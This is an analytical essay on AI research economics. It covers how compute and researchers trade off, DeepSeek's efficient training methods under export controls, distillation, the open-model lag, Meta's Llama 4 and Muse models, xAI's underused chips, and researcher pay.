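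A harder problem is that almost everything in the dataset rose together. Over these years researchers learned that bigger models work better, and investors became willing to pay for them. Both changes would have raised compute per employee even if chip prices hadn't changed, and the increase would appear in the regression as an effect of cheaper chips. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that growth in training compute explains much of the variation. More data of the same kind wouldn't help much, since a lab's 2025 figures would mostly continue the same trends.

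I would give little weight to either the estimate of 2.58, which suggests that researchers can replace chips, or the estimate near zero, which suggests that they can't. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings "inconclusive". Other researchers still cite one side of the result. Tadepalli, for example, cites the 2025 paper when warning that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour and so hold back progress.

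### Asking research managers

Cunningham and colleagues avoid needing a value for σ in their calibration by assuming that staff and experimental compute both triple every year. Research effort then triples too, whatever the values of σ and the weights. METR (2026), in a note by two of the paper's co-authors, calls the calibration "very loose". The assumption also can't help predict what happens when a lab gets ten times the chips and no extra staff.

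The simplest improvement would be for labs to publish what they spend on experimental compute each year and how many researchers and engineers they employ. Real figures would then replace the one-third assumption, but common trends would still be a problem.

The survey of research managers that Cunningham and colleagues suggest could avoid that problem. Their paper does not say how to turn managers' answers about doubling staff, compute or both into σ, but the CES model makes it fairly simple. If σ = 1, multiplying the first two answers gives the third. A smaller product means that the inputs are complements, and a larger one that they are substitutes. Here are three invented sets of answers:

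| Twice the staff | Twice the compute | Twice both | Product of the first two | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20× | 1.30× | 1.80× | 1.56 | 0.4 |
| 1.30× | 1.40× | 1.80× | 1.82 | 1.1 |
| 1.35× | 1.40× | 1.80× | 1.89 | 1.9 |

The third answer is below 2 because of duplicated work.

Small differences in managers' answers about doubling compute produce very different values of σ, and no manager can forecast progress to the nearest 5%. Asking about ten times the compute would distinguish these values much better, but few managers have seen compute grow that much without a large increase in staff at the same time. Managers who want more chips also have a reason to exaggerate what they would do with them.

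### Randomised trials

The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose would replace managers' opinions about staff and compute with results. The size of trial needed can be estimated from the first row of the survey table, where doubling both inputs achieves about 15% more than the separate gains would predict. If teams with identical resources typically differ by about 50% in how much progress they make, a trial would need about 800 teams, more than any lab has, for an effect of that size to reach twice its standard error.

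The trial would need far fewer teams if the differences in resources were larger. With tenfold changes and the same σ of 0.4, the gain from raising both inputs is 3.3 times what the separate gains would predict, and about a dozen teams would be enough to detect the difference. The lab could do this without extra resources by leaving some teams alone and cutting others to a tenth of their usual chips, staff, or both, because the CES formula applies equally to cuts and increases.

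Such a trial could understate how much compute matters to the lab as a whole, because a team that loses most of its chips for three months can borrow results from other teams or switch to projects that need little compute. It could also overstate compute's importance, because a lab that had years to adjust to a shortage might cope better than a team that had to adjust at once.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper variant that uses AI agents instead of human researchers. Agents are easy to copy, so the experimenters could afford hundreds of "teams" of equal ability. But agents may not do research the way people do. The agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, tuned settings well but relied on people for new ideas. A trial with agents like these could exaggerate the value of extra compute for a human team. The experimenters would also have to count the chips that run the agents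 separately from those the agents use for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials to measure σ, and Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside frontier labs as future work in September 2026. Nobody appears to have published results from such a trial yet. Trials that used only small models would not settle the near-frontier question, and only a few companies have enough chips to use large ones.

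## Labs with little compute: does scarcity produce efficient methods?

American export controls come fairly close to a randomized experiment on labs' access to chips. Since October 2022 they have restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to Chinese companies. Chinese labs have nevertheless stayed within months of the leaders, and some people think the shortage helped. The Decoder reports one commentator's argument that scarcity forced the Beijing lab Moonshot to innovate, and that "a small lab with taste" can reduce the compute a frontier model needs.

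The claim is that when chips are scarce, researchers focus on using them efficiently and find methods that labs with more chips overlook. The strongest version implies that giving a lab ten times as many chips could slow its algorithmic progress.

The economist John Hicks made a similar argument about wages in 1932: when an input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. This effect, which economists call induced innovation, changes what a lab works on but not necessarily how much it discovers in total. Suppose two labs have the same staff, but one has a tenth of the other's chips. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, the lab with fewer chips can do 0.32 units of research for every unit the other lab does. If it devotes 80% of its effort to saving compute and the other lab devotes only 40%, it still does less of this work, 0.25 units against 0.40.

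Richer labs also have good reason to save compute. If OpenAI spends about $25 billion on R&D compute in 2026, a method that saves 10% is worth $2.5 billion a year to it. In a 2010 paper about labour shortages, Daron Acemoglu showed that scarcity speeds up invention overall only if new inventions make an extra unit of the scarce input less valuable, and slows it down if they make that unit more valuable. Better training methods seem to make compute more valuable. Josephson quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that companies typically respond to efficiency gains by spending more on training.

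### DeepSeek-V3's training bill

The best-known evidence that scarcity produces efficient methods is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours to train and outperformed all other open models. Those included Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours to train.

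The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain that its links to other chips in the same server run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. It does the arithmetic used in training just as fast, so the chip-hours are comparable. Most of the 11-fold difference comes from how much arithmetic each model needs per token:

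| Source of the difference | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion | 9.8× |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05× |
| Operations per chip-hour | 1.33 × 10¹⁸ | 1.24 × 10¹⁸ | 1.07× |
| Total chip-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million | 11.1× |

DeepSeek got only about 7% more operations out of each chip-hour than Meta, although it used low-precision arithmetic that can run up to twice as fast. The slower links between its chips and the heavy data traffic in its design probably offset most of that gain.

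Comparisons in dollars make the gap look larger. DeepSeek estimated its training cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an estimate of $170 million for Llama, about 30 times as much. That estimate works out to roughly $5.50 per chip-hour. At DeepSeek's price, Llama would have cost $62 million, about 11 times as much as DeepSeek's model.

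DeepSeek reports that its figure also excludes earlier research and ablations. At the companies with usable spending figures, final runs used between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute. If the same was true of DeepSeek, its R&D compute for the model cost between about $22 million and $56 million. Post-training accounts for only 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, partly because DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3 from a model in its own R1 series. The figure excludes the cost of training that other model.

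*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas to estimate that a model of this design needs about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. So the run used little compute mainly because of the design DeepSeek chose.

### What each method saves

In a dense model such as Llama, every token passes through every parameter. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 instead contain 257 small sub-networks, called experts. One expert processes every token, and a router picks eight of the other 256 for each token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. This mixture-of-experts design accounts for nearly all of the saving in operations per token.

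If the router keeps picking the same few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. To spread the work, earlier developers added a penalty to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek adds an adjustable number to each expert's score, and this number affects only which experts the router picks. After every training step, the software lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

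Low-precision training stores numbers in fewer bits. DeepSeek did most of its large multiplications in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which halves the memory they need and in theory doubles their speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can spoil the accuracy of all the values that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of values its own scale. It also moved running totals into 32-bit arithmetic after every 128 terms, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of accuracy when adding 8-bit products. In trial runs, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

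Multi-head latent attention saves memory when a model generates text. For each new token, a Transformer needs numbers called keys and values from all the earlier tokens, and it keeps them in a cache. DeepSeek's method multiplies a token's internal representation, h, by a matrix to get a much shorter vector, c. The cache holds c, and two other matrices turn it back into keys and values:

c = W_down · h

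keys = W_key · c, values = W_value · c

The model learns all three matrices during training. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, including 64 for word order, whereas standard attention with the same number of heads would store 32,768. The total is 70 kilobytes per token over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, compared with 516 for Llama. A text of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. This helps pretraining little, but it makes serving customers and generating answers for reinforcement learning cheaper.

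The shortage most clearly affected how DeepSeek-V3 moves data. DeepSeek avoided splitting single layers among chips during training because splitting them requires fast links that the H800 lacks. It also distributed the experts over eight groups of chips and let each token use experts in at most four groups, which reduced traffic over the slow connections between servers. Researchers with H100s would have had less reason to work around slow links, so this is a good example of induced innovation. According to Zhao and colleagues, regulation also kept the cluster to just over 2,000 chips, although its network could have supported 16,384.

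### Ideas from before the shortage

Most of DeepSeek's methods built on ideas from richer companies, and several of those ideas were older than the export controls.

| Method | Earlier work | What DeepSeek added |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google, from 2017 | Smaller and more numerous experts, balancing without a strong penalty |
| 8-bit training | Nvidia software and several research groups | Finer scaling, use in a very large open model |
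| Smaller attention cache | Google's multi-query attention, 2019 | Compression into one short vector |
| Multi-token prediction | Meta, 2024 | A modified version |

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in May 2024, is the most original of these. In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that it began with a young researcher's personal interest in how attention designs had evolved. A team then spent months making it work. This seems to owe more to talent and freedom than to a chip shortage. But Liang also said that DeepSeek studied new designs to get stronger models out of limited resources, and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

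DeepSeek also needed fairly large experiments. It tested 8-bit training on a model with about 230 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active, for roughly a trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that test took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4% of the compute for the final run, and the 16-bit run used for comparison took the same amount. A lab that has enough compute for only a few tests of this size has to leave other ideas untested.

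A tight budget can also lead a lab to copy an existing design. The developers of the South Korean model A.X K1 had about four months and a fixed amount of compute. They chose a mixture of experts with multi-head latent attention and 61 layers, the same number of layers as DeepSeek-V3 (*A.X K1 Technical Report*, 2026).

Luck matters too. Moonshot was the first to use the Muon optimizer in a very large model, but *Dion3* (2026) attributes this success to several favourable circumstances. Older versions of two standard software packages happened to divide data among chips in a way that suited Muon. Moonshot's model consisted mostly of small experts, which kept Muon's calculations manageable. Moonshot also split the model among chips in a way that spread those calculations out. None of these circumstances depended on a shortage of chips.

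### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek has continued to reduce memory use. At a million tokens, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache of the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a still smaller cache of 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model. Hicks would have expected this from a lab with few chips, but any company that runs AI agents on long documents would want the same savings.

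DeepSeek has also increased its use of compute. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with fewer FLOP, and announces a plan to scale up pretraining. By the rule of six, the main training run for the larger V4 model took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's.

DeepSeek also borrowed two important parts of V4, Muon and hyper-connections. Hyper-connections widen the channel that carries information from layer to layer. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers, and it improved on the original design by fixing this. It required each row and column of the matrix that mixes the channel's contents to add up to 1, so that signals cannot keep growing.

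V4.1-Flash is better evidence for the claim. Before post-training, it roughly matched the larger V4 model in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a quarter of the active parameters. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better data. DeepSeek also says the post-training involved "no algorithmic innovation", only more data, tasks and practice. The finished model still trails the largest models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

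### Richer labs can use the same methods

Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at large scale. The gain from a mixture of experts, for example, grows with compute, so a rival with ten times the chips can benefit more from the design than DeepSeek does. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so the rival doesn't have to discover them. One exception is 8-bit training, where rounding errors get worse as models grow, so a larger lab might have to do more work to use it.

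Richer labs may also have had equally good methods that they kept secret. Amodei has written that every frontier company regularly finds ways to cut compute, often by a factor of 1.2, sometimes by 2, and occasionally by 10. He runs one of those companies and supports export controls, so he has an interest in making DeepSeek's work look ordinary.

Liang had no such interest, and his estimate was less flattering to Chinese labs. In the same interview, he guessed that the best of them needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign labs for the same result, with a factor of two coming from model design and training and another factor of two from data. DeepSeek had already introduced its new attention method by then. Liang could not see OpenAI's or Google's internal work, but his guess is the best evidence here that almost two years of export controls had not made Chinese labs more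 efficient overall.

DeepSeek may have overtaken some of those rivals since. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and guesses ten times as much for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used little compute for the later stages. DeepSeek also started out knowing that the approach worked, which OpenAI had to discover.

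Survivorship bias makes the claim that scarcity produces efficient methods look stronger than it is. Hundreds of university groups and small companies have had too few chips, and most are not known for efficient methods. People cite DeepSeek and Moonshot because those labs succeeded, and talent may explain their success better than scarcity does. Chip analyst Dylan Patel, also quoted in The Decoder, credits Moonshot's "extremely talented small team" with making up for much of its compute deficit.

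### Copying and distillation

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up by inventing or copying better methods, or by training on the leaders' outputs. A tenfold gap is realistic for some labs, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Epoch AI concludes that labs with little compute probably do not innovate faster, and may well be slower. Labs with more compute can run more experiments, and many of the most important innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch AI concedes that discovering these may not have taken much compute, which fits Barnett's catalogue. One argument for scarcity is that a lab with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails, so it can take more risks.

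Copying richer labs helps labs with little compute, but less than one might expect. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, seven months after its release. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, the team used about half as much training compute, but its model scored 80% on a standard accuracy measure against AlphaFold's 90%. Richer labs can also copy poorer ones, especially when the poorer labs publish their models. A lab that learns a method on the day of a release still needs months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research.

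Distillation favours the poorer lab much more, because the leader has already paid for the capability. DeepSeek trained several small models on about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, a tiny amount next to the trillions used in pretraining. These are some of the results:

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
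| Distilled | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The small models kept most of R1's ability in mathematics but lost much more in science. A benchmark in a narrow area can therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is. Epoch AI guesses that across a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. Labs still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to develop reasoning in many settings.

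Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the alleged distillation as "industrial-scale". MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. If these accusations are right, some of the efficiency credited to scarcity came from richer labs' compute.

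Recent events give some support to this. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. An unnamed source attributed the delay partly to American companies becoming better at preventing distillation. A lab that relied only on its own efficient methods would not have had this problem. In the same month, though, Z.ai released a smaller model with 750 billion parameters and a new design, and says it performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that claim is accurate, the model could be another case of scarcity directing research.

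### The gap in late 2026

The most common measure of how well these labs are doing is how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of each open-weight model and the release of the first proprietary model that scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
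|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, but its lag had grown to 93 days. Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, and DeepSeek placed V4 three to six months behind the best models.

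These figures alone are a poor test of whether scarcity produces efficient methods. Meta and Amazon have plenty of chips, and Amazon's model had the longest lag in the table. The leading labs may also have reached the same scores much earlier in private. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging models from different periods on one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the concerns of its time.

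Still, we can use the lag to estimate how much of their compute deficit the Chinese labs have made up. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year and their methods become three to ten times as efficient, so their effective compute grows 12- to 40-fold. A lab with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would then be about 7 to 11 months behind. A lag of 4.4 months implies a shortfall in effective compute of only 2.5- to 3.9-fold, so the lab must have made up a factor of 2.6 to 4 in some other way. Epoch AI estimates that distillation alone could be enough, so the lag could be this small even if Chinese labs are no better at finding algorithms. The calculation is rough, and it overstates what they have made up if their deficit is smaller than tenfold.

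Scarcity's effect on efficiency may well be smaller for Moonshot than for DeepSeek. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as R1, and Moonshot did not sell it at a discount as DeepSeek had done. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Moonshot trained it on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, obtained through two other Chinese companies. The report says neither company had enough chips, so Moonshot had to work out how to link servers in separate data centres. The shortage again produced a workaround, but Moonshot still needed to obtain advanced chips to train the model. OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* reports that a successor would be larger still and need more Nvidia chips.

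Moonshot itself does not seem to expect scarcity to help. In November 2026, a new American rule began restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

We could use that forecast to estimate how strongly progress depends on compute if we knew what share of Moonshot's chips are overseas. If the pace of progress is proportional to compute, losing half of the chips would double the interval between releases. Moonshot would have to lose three-quarters of them to have the same effect if the pace rises with the square root of compute. But the interval also depends on the final training run, which takes longer on fewer chips even if researchers keep finding better methods at the same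 speed.

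## Labs with abundant compute that trailed, and the price of talent

In early 2025 Meta lost its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek, despite having far more chips. xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, built data centres faster than its rivals and then rented much of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. Both cases show that chips alone are not enough. They are weaker evidence that extra chips do little for research, because neither lab clearly had more chips than the leaders. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 put Meta's frontier lab fourth in compute and xAI fifth, behind OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, although the ranges for the top four overlap.

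### The failure of Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 with misleading benchmark scores. The team had used different models for different benchmarks. As he left the company, Yann LeCun admitted in an interview summarised by The Decoder that "results were fudged a little bit."

Behemoth, the largest version, had deeper problems. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, blame several decisions for its failure. One was chunked attention, which cuts a text into fixed blocks and, in most layers, stops a token from drawing on anything before its own block. This saves memory but hurts long chains of reasoning, which span many blocks. Another was to let each expert in the network pick its tokens, instead of having a router pick experts for each token. This spreads the work evenly during training, but a model writes its answers one token at a time, so the experts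 then have almost nothing to choose from. Meta switched to the usual method partway through the run, and the model ended up worse than if it had used that method throughout. Meta also changed its source of web data during the run and struggled to clean the new text.

Meta had enough chips to catch some of these problems with smaller experiments. But according to Patel and colleagues, Meta put some design choices into the model without proper ablations, and probably lacked the tests that would have shown the damage to long reasoning. The team also had competing research directions and nobody to choose between them. If this account is right, Meta lacked judgement and organisation more than compute. However, the account is an outside reconstruction that Meta has not confirmed.

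It's also unclear how much compute the Llama team had. Meta told investors in early 2025 that most of its capital spending supported its core business, and Epoch AI cites estimates that only about half of its AI chips went to frontier AI in the middle of that year. The rest ran the systems that select posts and ads. Patel and colleagues call Meta "GPU-poor" per researcher before its overhaul, so the Llama 4 team may have lacked both compute and talent.

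### Hiring a new team

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by setting up Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. Meta invested $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a training-data supplier, in a deal that also brought Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, to Meta. Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence plans* (2025) reports that the unit's new chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, came from OpenAI.

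Meta's typical offer to the people it wanted was $200 million over four years, about 100 times what their peers earned, according to Patel and colleagues. Matt Deitke, a young researcher who preferred to stay with his own start-up, refused $125 million, met Zuckerberg and then accepted a package reportedly worth up to $250 million, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*. For comparison, the median chief executive of an S&P company earned $17.1 million in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Meta disputes the reports, and its spokesman called claims of $300 million packages false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

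Meta also offered compute. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to invest ‘hundreds of billions’ in new multi-gigawatt AI data centers* (2025) quotes a post in which Zuckerberg promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher". In an interview excerpted in Siegler's *Meta’s AI Relativity Theory*, he said that recruits used to ask how big their team would be, but now want "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs". The compute can cost as much as the pay. At $2 per GPU-hour, reserving 3,000 H100s for one researcher costs about $53 million a year, slightly more than a year's share of a $200 million package.

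If leading researchers choose employers partly for their compute, they presumably expect to achieve more with it. They know the work well, so their choices are some evidence that experiment compute helps. But the claim that they choose this way comes mainly from Zuckerberg, who was recruiting at the time, and a researcher might want a large private allocation just to avoid competing with colleagues for chips.

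### The Muse models

The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods. Meta then fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that the new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick, the mid-sized Llama 4 model, with less than a tenth of the compute.

Meta's tenfold gain in nine months is a measure of algorithmic efficiency, so it is more useful here than any ranking. That is faster than most estimates of progress at the frontier, but Meta started from a weak recipe, and its recruits knew what worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its supply of chips was also growing, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the gain came from the new people and how much from extra experiments.

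Meta's Muse Spark ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Life After Llama*. But in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) found that it trailed DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks, although both companies had far fewer chips than Meta. They argued that, so soon after Meta had replaced its team, its rate of improvement mattered more than its position, and they did not expect it to match OpenAI or Anthropic before the end of 2026.

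Meta did improve quickly. By September, Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index with a score of 62, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). In October, the larger Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points below Claude Opus 5.5 (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026). The lower score probably reflects harder tests, since Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists many of its earlier tests as retired.

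In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) lists Muse Wonder, the weaker of the two Wonder models, at 44. This 21-point gap exaggerates how far behind Meta was. The fairer comparison is with Muse Wonder Full, which trailed by nine points if the tests had not changed again since October.

Chips explain part of Meta's recovery, but not necessarily because they sped up algorithmic discovery. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the new models' better performance on unfamiliar tasks to larger, stronger base models, trained at the company's new Prometheus data centre. Meta also assigned about 3,000 engineers to write tasks for reinforcement learning, according to Kan and colleagues, so better data is another possible cause.

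### xAI's spare chips

xAI installed its first 100,000 chips at Colossus, its site in Memphis, in 122 days, and doubled that number in another 92. Sacra's *xAI's Colossus GPU Advantage* predicted that this would let xAI test more versions of its models and potentially leapfrog its competitors. For its next site, Colossus 2, xAI put in about 200 megawatts of cooling within six months. Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months for a similar step, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

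xAI's models did not stay ahead for long. Grok 4 performed about as well as GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 but used roughly five times as much training compute, and Epoch AI considers both Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size. By May 2026 xAI was behind on coding, according to a Bloomberg story that the Miami Herald ran as *Anthropic signs computing deal with SpaceX to meet AI demand*. Despite xAI's abundant compute, every founder except Musk had also left by then, and the last to leave, Ross Nordeen, joined Anthropic's compute team.

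xAI used its chips poorly too. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* includes a report that xAI had about 500,000 of them and got only 11% of their theoretical speed in useful arithmetic. Most rivals find it hard to exceed 40%. At those rates, xAI's whole fleet did about as much work as 140,000 chips would do at a rival that managed 40%.

Bloomberg took the 11% as a sign that xAI had more chips than it needed. Chips can fall this far below their top speed because they sit idle between experiments or because their software is inefficient. In either case, more or better engineers and researchers would have got more out of the same chips. We would expect such low utilization from a lab with too few good people for its hardware, and extra chips would do little for that lab until it fixed the shortage.

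The rental deals appear to confirm that xAI had more chips than it was using. SpaceX, which acquired the lab in February 2026, wrote in its prospectus that the agreement with Anthropic lets it "monetize unused compute capacity", as quoted in SOURCE // NEWS's *Anthropic to Pay xAI $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute Capacity*. In June, SpaceX agreed to rent about 110,000 more chips to Google for $920 million a month from October, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour.

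At such prices, even a lab with good uses for its chips might rent them out. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart (2026) calculate in *Meta Compute* that the two deals bring in three and four times as much per megawatt as other providers charge. SpaceX can also end the Anthropic deal with 90 days' notice if it wants the chips back. Tom's Hardware suggests another reason for renting out Colossus 1, that its mix of chip types makes it poorly suited to training. But Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2, according to prospectus text quoted by Willison. xAI was training Grok 5 at the same site, so it had not given up on large training runs.

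### Why these rankings are a poor test

Two companies are too few for a statistical comparison, and they differ from the leaders in much more than chips per researcher. For example, Meta wants to build assistants for the billions of people who use its apps, whereas Anthropic has concentrated on coding. Artificial Analysis tests coding, office work, science and general knowledge, so its index favours labs that focus on those abilities.

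Rankings also don't account for the compute used to train a model, so they don't show how fast a lab was finding better algorithms. A lab with inefficient methods can reach the top with an enormous training run, as xAI briefly came close to doing. A lab that has greatly improved its methods can still place fourth if it has only trained a fairly small model, and Meta described Muse Spark as the first step on its scaling ladder.

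Meta increased its spending on chips because it had fallen behind, so a comparison at a single point in time could also link abundant compute with weak models even if compute helps a great deal. Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. If extra experiments help, the results should appear in Meta's 2027 models.

Meta also has reasons to buy chips that are unrelated to research. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the company could make its advertising systems more than ten times as complex, or earn about $10 billion a year by renting out 200 megawatts at SpaceX's prices. Those options make the chips a fairly safe purchase even if the lab fails.

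### What a $200 million offer implies

Zuckerberg said in an interview that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should do whatever it takes to get the best 50 or 70 researchers. Sixty researchers at $200 million each would cost $12 billion. If Meta spends $200 billion on compute, they would cover their cost by together making that compute 6% more productive.

The same researcher is worth much less to a lab with little compute. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on experiments in 2024, so a researcher paid $50 million a year would have justified the cost by making those experiments about 1% more productive. At MiniMax, which spent roughly $110 million on experiments in a year, the same researcher would have had to make them nearly 50% more productive. Ordinary salaries follow the same pattern. Epoch AI reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn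 about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

All this suggests that chips and researchers are complements, but only in a loose sense. In the CES formula, more compute makes an extra researcher more valuable at any σ above zero, including values at which the two are good substitutes. What differs is how the total value of research divides between them. This table shows the effect of ten times the compute with the same staff, starting from equal shares:

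| σ | Value of one more researcher | Researchers' share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.8× | 20% |
| 1 | 3.2× | 50% |
| 0.61 | 3.5× | 81% |

High pay for researchers therefore isn't enough to show that σ is below 1. Their share of research spending would also have to rise as compute per researcher grows. Zuckerberg said that the cost of recruiting them is "still quite small compared to the overall investment", which suggests a low share. But that investment includes chips for serving users and selecting advertisements.

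More compute also can't explain how suddenly pay rose. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, top packages reached $500,000 by 2017 and passed $700,000 around 2023. An offer of $50 million a year in 2025 is about 70 times the 2023 figure. The people receiving these packages are not strictly comparable, and research may have become more valuable to companies in those two years. Still, in the table, even a tenfold increase in compute raises a researcher's value by a factor of only 1.8 to 3.5.

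Some of the difference probably pays for secrets, because a researcher who moves from a leading lab knows which ideas worked there and which failed. If only one of five promising ideas works at large scale, a recruit who already knows which one it is can save the lab four expensive tests. Patel and colleagues expected Meta's new staff to help "massively" with reasoning, where Meta was far behind. This knowledge is most valuable to a lab that trails, and it loses value once rivals' methods become widely known. It makes one lab more efficient without adding a new discovery to the field.

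Meta also gains when a rival loses someone. Patel and colleagues think that Zuckerberg's offers hurt competitors even when researchers turned them down, because the competitors had to pay more to keep their staff. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI responded with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees collect their shares sooner. An offer can therefore be worth making even if the pay is well above what the researcher would add to Meta's own work.

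## What researchers say limits their work

In the summer of 2022, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 American AI researchers about the project that had contributed most to their field (*Resource Democratization*, 2024). About 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, and 52% said the same of large amounts of compute.

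These ratings are weak evidence of what was scarce, because a project can depend heavily on something its team has plenty of. The survey's budget question is more useful. If their budget doubled, 52% of respondents would first hire researchers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute and a similar share would first spend the money on data. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute.

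Few of the survey respondents did the kind of work that frontier labs do. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey were academics. Few respondents were in the top category for compute use, which started at 50,000 GPU-hours, about 1% of what Reflection needed for Beam's main training run. Leading labs also divide their money very differently. Compute probably made up more than 60% of Anthropic's R&D expense in early 2026.

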